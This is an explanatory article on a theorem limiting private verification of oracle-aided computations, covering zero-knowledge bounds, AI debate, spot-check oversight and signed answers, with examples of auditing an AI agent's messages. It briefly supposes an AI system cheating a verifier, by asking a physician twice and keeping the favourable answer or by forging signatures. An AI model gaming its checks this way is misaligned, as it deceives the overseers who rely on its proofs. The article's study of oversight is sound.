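The theorem is that at least one computation of this kind has no zero-knowledge proof. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown in 2025 that a verifier can't always check such computations quickly. The new result holds even if the verifier is allowed to work much longer than the computation takes, so giving it more time doesn't solve the privacy problem.

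The limit also holds for a weaker kind of privacy called witness hiding. The verifier may learn part of the private data, but can't recover all of it or find other data that would pass the same check. For example, the business partner might learn that the molecule contains a certain ring of atoms, but not its full structure. Zero knowledge is stricter, so a computation that rules out witness hiding also rules out zero knowledge.

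The oracle in the theorem is a random oracle, which gives every possible question a random answer and then always repeats it.

### A table with eight rows

A table with eight rows, labelled 000 to 111, illustrates the argument. Each row stands for a possible molecule and contains three random bits, one for each test, where 0 means that the molecule passed. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, and the witness is that row's label. The verifier can look up any bit, but it has to name the row, just as a laboratory can't test a molecule without having it.

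Each row has a 1 in 8 chance of being all zeros, so the chance that no row is all zeros is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. The real table below has no all-zero rows.

| Row | Real table | Cheating prover's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 001 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 010 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 011 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 100 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 101 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |

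The claim is false for the real table. A cheating prover picks a row at random, here 101, and makes a copy of the table in which that row is all zeros. It then runs the honest prover's program on the copy, with 101 as the witness, and sends the resulting messages to the verifier.

Now suppose the copy were the real table. The claim would be true and the prover honest, so the verifier should accept. But the verifier would receive the same messages as it does from the cheating prover, whom it should reject. The two tables differ only in row 101, so the verifier can tell the cases apart only by looking up a bit in that row. If it doesn't, it gives the same verdict in both cases and gets one of them wrong.

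A reliable verifier therefore has to check row 101. But when the claim is true, 101 is the secret, so a verifier that checks that row has learned it. Checking other rows as a disguise doesn't help, because anyone with a list of the checked rows can look up each one in full and see which is all zeros.

The theorem's proof needs a table too large to search. The eight-row table is too small, because anyone can read all 24 bits and see whether any row is all zeros. If each row had 128 bits and there were a row for every 128-bit label, someone who looked at a trillion rows would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding an all-zero row. The chance that the table has no such row would rise only slightly, to about 37%.

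For large tables, Chiesa and colleagues prove that three kinds of failure can't all be rare:

α + β + ε > 0.36

α is the verifier's error rate on true claims and β its error rate on false ones. ε is the chance that the table contains a witness and that somebody who saw what the verifier saw can recover one. If α and β are each 1%, ε must be more than 34%. This is worse than it sounds, because the proof counts only tables with exactly one all-zero row, which make up about 37% of the total. Among those, the secret gets out more than nine times in ten.

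### Debate and spot checks

In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Debate can make checking quick in cases where a single prover can't, provided that one of the debaters is truthful.

Debate doesn't solve the privacy problem. If both debaters receive the medical records, the dishonest one can send them to the judge. If only the prover receives them, they must stay hidden from the opponent and the judge together, since those two might cooperate. But a single verifier could run both the opponent's and the judge's programs, so the debate is no more private than a check with one prover, and the theorem applies again. This part of the result does not cover an opponent that needs impractical amounts of computing time.

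In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the need for a truthful debater by considering only robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. They see this as a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. If a false conclusion requires at least 10% of the physician's answers to be wrong, 44 random checks would find a wrong answer about 99% of the time.

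Later work has made this more efficient. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) let the verifier return the prover to an earlier saved state and question it again, so the prover can't adjust its answers based on previous questions. In a test with an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier typically put about 76 questions to the classifier, even for a computation that used 67 million.

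However, asking fewer questions may not protect the data, because the verifier sees every question it checks. Chiesa and colleagues point out that a single question about whether a particular molecule binds to its target reveals the whole molecule.

### How signed answers restore privacy

The verifier in the table had to look up the answers itself because it had no other way to check that they were genuine. A digital signature would let it check them without looking them up. When the prover sends a question q to a signed oracle, the oracle returns the answer a and a signature σ on the pair (q, a). For the fitness assessment, this would work as follows.

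1. The AI system asks the physician the medical questions, such as whether a certain history of fainting makes work at heights unsafe.
2. The physician answers each question and signs the pair.
3. The AI system runs the checking procedure with those answers.
4. It proves to the employer, in zero knowledge, that it has records and signed answers for which the procedure accepts, and that every signature is valid.

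The AI system could instead convince the employer by sending all the signed pairs, but the questions would reveal the employee's history. To check the proof, the employer needs only the physician's public key and never has to ask the physician anything. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so standard zero-knowledge methods can handle it. To cheat, the AI system would have to forge a signature.

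Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every oracle, assuming that suitable hash functions exist, but they have not built it. In their simple version, a cheat has a chance of up to about three-quarters of surviving one round of checking, so the parties repeat the check. After 128 repetitions, the chance is at most about 1 in 10¹⁶. The researchers expect newer proof systems to make the method efficient. They wrote the impossibility proof themselves, but used AI tools to draft the proofs about debate and signed answers, then revised and checked those drafts.

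The employer also has to exchange messages with the AI system. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, independently used signed answers to design proofs that anyone can check later without contacting the source. The prover can also extend the proof as its work continues, which would suit an agent on a long task. But they aim to keep proofs short and don't address privacy.

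### What the signer sees

| Source of answers | Who signs | What the signer sees |
|---|---|---|
| A physician | The physician | Whatever the questions say about the employee's health |
| A laboratory test | The laboratory | The molecule it tests |
| A database or an AI model | Trusted hardware that runs it | The query |

The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret, and the employee has to trust the signer to keep the questions private.

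How much privacy is lost depends on who has already seen the data. The occupational physician would review the records anyway, so signing the answers exposes nothing new. But a laboratory hired only to test the molecule learns a secret it would not otherwise have known.

In the theorem, an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but a human signer might not. A physician might say no one day and yes another, so an AI system could ask twice and use only the favourable answer. Numbering the signed answers might expose this, if the proof had to account for every number. A database that changes raises a similar problem, and Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including its version in the question.

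The public part of the claim must also link the records to the right employee. Otherwise, the physician might give honest answers about a healthier person's records. This is another form of Gopalakrishna's source-integrity gap.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not affect checks that are ordinary computations, such as whether Ana's agent stayed within its spending limit. Chiesa and colleagues cite existing systems that audit private AI models or certify that decisions are fair. In these systems, the auditor can write the whole test as a program. An AI model's verdict is also an ordinary computation, though it is slow to prove.

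Some checks that use an oracle are also easy to keep private. If Ana's cover is in dollars and the clinic's fee is in euros, both agents can look up the exchange rate without revealing anything about her. Privacy is difficult to keep when the question sent to the oracle contains the secret.

A physician also differs from a random oracle, whose answer about one row is no guide to its answer about another. Physicians usually give similar answers about similar patients and can explain why. If a hospital had a rule barring anyone who has had a seizure in the past year from working at heights, that part of the assessment would become an ordinary computation. The theorem proves only that no method works for every oracle, so a private check of the physician's assessment may still be possible, but anyone who offers one without signatures has to explain what it assumes about the physician.

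### Who could judge Ana's agent

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether any of the 200 messages Ana's agent sent the insurer last year implied her illness. The private data are the messages and her diagnosis, and the oracle is a person who can judge what a reader would infer. To ask that person about a message, the regulator has to show them the message, so the regulator has to read it first.

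A trusted person therefore has to read the messages, and Ana's doctor is a good candidate because she already knows the diagnosis. She could sign a yes or no for each message. Ana's provider could then prove to the regulator that the doctor had answered "no" for every message on the list, without revealing any of them. The insurer's own records would have to confirm that the list was complete. The regulator would be relying on the doctor's judgement, so it might prefer an independent physician, but then one more person would learn about Ana's illness.

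Spot checks would save the doctor time but would not settle this question, because a single revealing message is enough to change the answer. A random sample of 20 out of 200 messages would have only a 10% chance of including it. Sampling suits a broader question, such as whether a provider's agents follow rules like Ana's at least 95% of the time.

At 30 seconds a message, the doctor would need 100 minutes to judge all 200, which is reasonable for a serious complaint. An agent that made 1,000 calls an hour would produce more than eight hours of reading every hour. To check that agent as it works, a monitor would have to rely on a language model's judgement instead of the doctor's, perhaps running the model in sealed hardware that signs its answers.
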